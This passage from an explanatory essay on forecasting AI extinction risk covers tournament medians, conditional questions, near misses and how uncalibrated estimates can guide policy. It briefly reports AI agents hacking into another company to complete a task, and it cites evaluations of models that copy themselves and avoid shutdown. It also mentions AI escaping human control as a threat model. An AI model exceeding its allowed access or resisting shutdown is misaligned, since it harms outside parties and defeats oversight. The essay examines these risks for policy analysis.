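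Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, arguing that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI development. That principle is about who must justify a policy and is not evidence about the size of the risk. A reader of their essay objected that if the risk is so uncertain, they cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make matters worse.

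Their argument is strongest against treating a survey median as a measured risk. It applies equally to low estimates, because the superforecasters' 0.38% is based on no better reference class, theory or track record than the experts' 3%.

### Questions that can be checked sooner

Since nobody can score extinction forecasts, researchers look for related questions that will have answers within a few years. These questions can test forecasters only if skill at answering them carries over to forecasting extinction.

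#### Milestones

Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of AI capabilities and economic effects, which resolve often enough to build a track record. Such forecasts need carefully defined questions. In 2024, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by performance on graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

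More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The outcome will help show which group better understood the pace of progress. It will be useful evidence about extinction risk only if people who judge the pace of AI well also judge its dangers well. There is reason to doubt this, because both groups in the 2023 collaboration expected powerful AI this century and still disagreed about what it would do.

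#### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how someone's estimate would change if a particular event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues give this example of a question about as informative as the better ones they found:

| | Concerned participant | Sceptical participant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the event happens by 2030 | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
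| Estimate if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |

The first row is the average of the last two, weighted by their probabilities. For the concerned participant, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. A consistent forecaster can therefore expect the answer to change the estimate, but not to raise or lower it on average. The event in the table would lower one participant's estimate and raise the other's, as the two groups usually found different questions informative.

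The best shared question was whether METR, which evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 5%, to 21.5 points.

Conditional questions can show whether people change their minds as they said they would. The stated changes must also be the right size to help calibrate a risk estimate, and nothing that happens by 2030 can confirm that they are. The 2026 panel made forecasts for slow and rapid progress, but at most one of those scenarios will happen, so at least one set of forecasts can never be scored.

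#### Near misses

The Los Angeles Times reports that about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem they had been given. Some people think this kind of event could lead to a loss of control, while others may see it as a serious security failure that was never close to killing anyone.

Near misses can help forecasters estimate catastrophic risk from AI if they agree beforehand on what counts as one, record them reliably, and have grounds to think that disasters start in the same way. Forecasters also need to know how often a near miss becomes a disaster. Suppose there are 30 near misses a year for ten years and none becomes a catastrophe. The 3/*n* rule then gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 1% on the chance that any one near miss becomes a catastrophe. At 30 near misses a year, that limit still allows a yearly risk of about 26%. The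 record also becomes less relevant whenever AI becomes more capable or developers tighten their safeguards.

#### Smaller incidents

The 2026 panel also estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happens at all, there is a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031.

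Superforecasters gave the higher figure here, but in the 2022 tournament they gave a much lower chance of extinction than the experts did. People who expect more small disasters do not necessarily expect more very large ones. Panel members mostly expected the harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which may have little in common with an AI system escaping human control.

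Even if an event that kills 50 people and one that kills a tenth of the world's population share a cause, the second kills about 800 million people, 16 million times as many. If the chance of exceeding a death toll is inversely proportional to the toll, about one in 16 million events that kill at least 50 people would kill at least 800 million. If the chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the toll, about one in 4,000 would. Forecasters could not tell from a few small incidents which assumption is closer to the truth.

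The MIT study has more questions and a nearer deadline, but their outcomes may also reveal little about the experts' accuracy. If 18 kinds of catastrophe each had an independent 10% chance of happening by 2030, there would be a 15% chance that none happened. If they all depended on the same developments, that chance could be as high as 90%. The absence of any catastrophe by 2030 would therefore not show that the experts were wrong.

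Measured amounts are more informative than yes-or-no outcomes. The panel forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. New figures each year will show who forecasts this kind of harm well, although most of the losses come from fraud.

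### Using estimates that nobody can calibrate

A decision depends on which side of a threshold the risk falls, so people can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on a probability. Suppose a $10 billion programme would reduce the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the cost per expected life saved would be:

| Risk of extinction without the programme | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
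|---|---|---|
| 3% | 24 million | about $400 |
| 0.38% | 3 million | about $3,300 |
| One in a million | 800 | $12.5 million |

The programme looks cheap at either of the tournament's medians, but much less so at a risk of one in a million. The disagreement between the medians would matter much more if the programme cost $10 trillion, because each life saved would then cost about $400,000 at a risk of 3% and $3.3 million at 0.38%.

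When the institute asked the tournament's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 more researchers among the major risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the 2023 collaboration thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this kind of arithmetic can justify almost anything, because the stakes are so large that even a 1% risk seems to call for drastic measures. The table also assumes that the programme would cut the risk by a tenth, which none of the forecasts can show. Another reader of their essay pointed out that policymakers need to know how an action would change the risk, and that it is unclear which precautions forecasters already assume. An estimate of 0.38% might be low because the danger is small, or because the forecaster expects governments to prevent it.

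Analysts can avoid false precision by evaluating a policy under both superforecasters' and experts' estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against the danger of biological catastrophes, treats the tournament's forecasts as the best available but notes that the two groups disagree substantially. If a policy is worthwhile under both sets of estimates, nobody has to decide which group to believe. If it is worthwhile under only one, the choice depends on a number that nobody can check, and officials should tell the public so.

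Comparing a risk estimate with a limit on tolerable risk shows whether people would accept the estimated risk, but the comparison is only as reliable as the estimate. IDM notes that many risk management systems treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. In a survey described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to pursue global leadership in AI.

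Governments can also act without estimating a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The Cosmos Institute suggests funding several approaches at once, starting with cheap, reversible steps, and setting thresholds of observable harm that would trigger a stronger response. For example, a government could decide now what it will require if evaluators find that an AI model can copy itself and avoid shutdown. It would still have to judge how dangerous that ability is, but it could check whether the trigger had been met.
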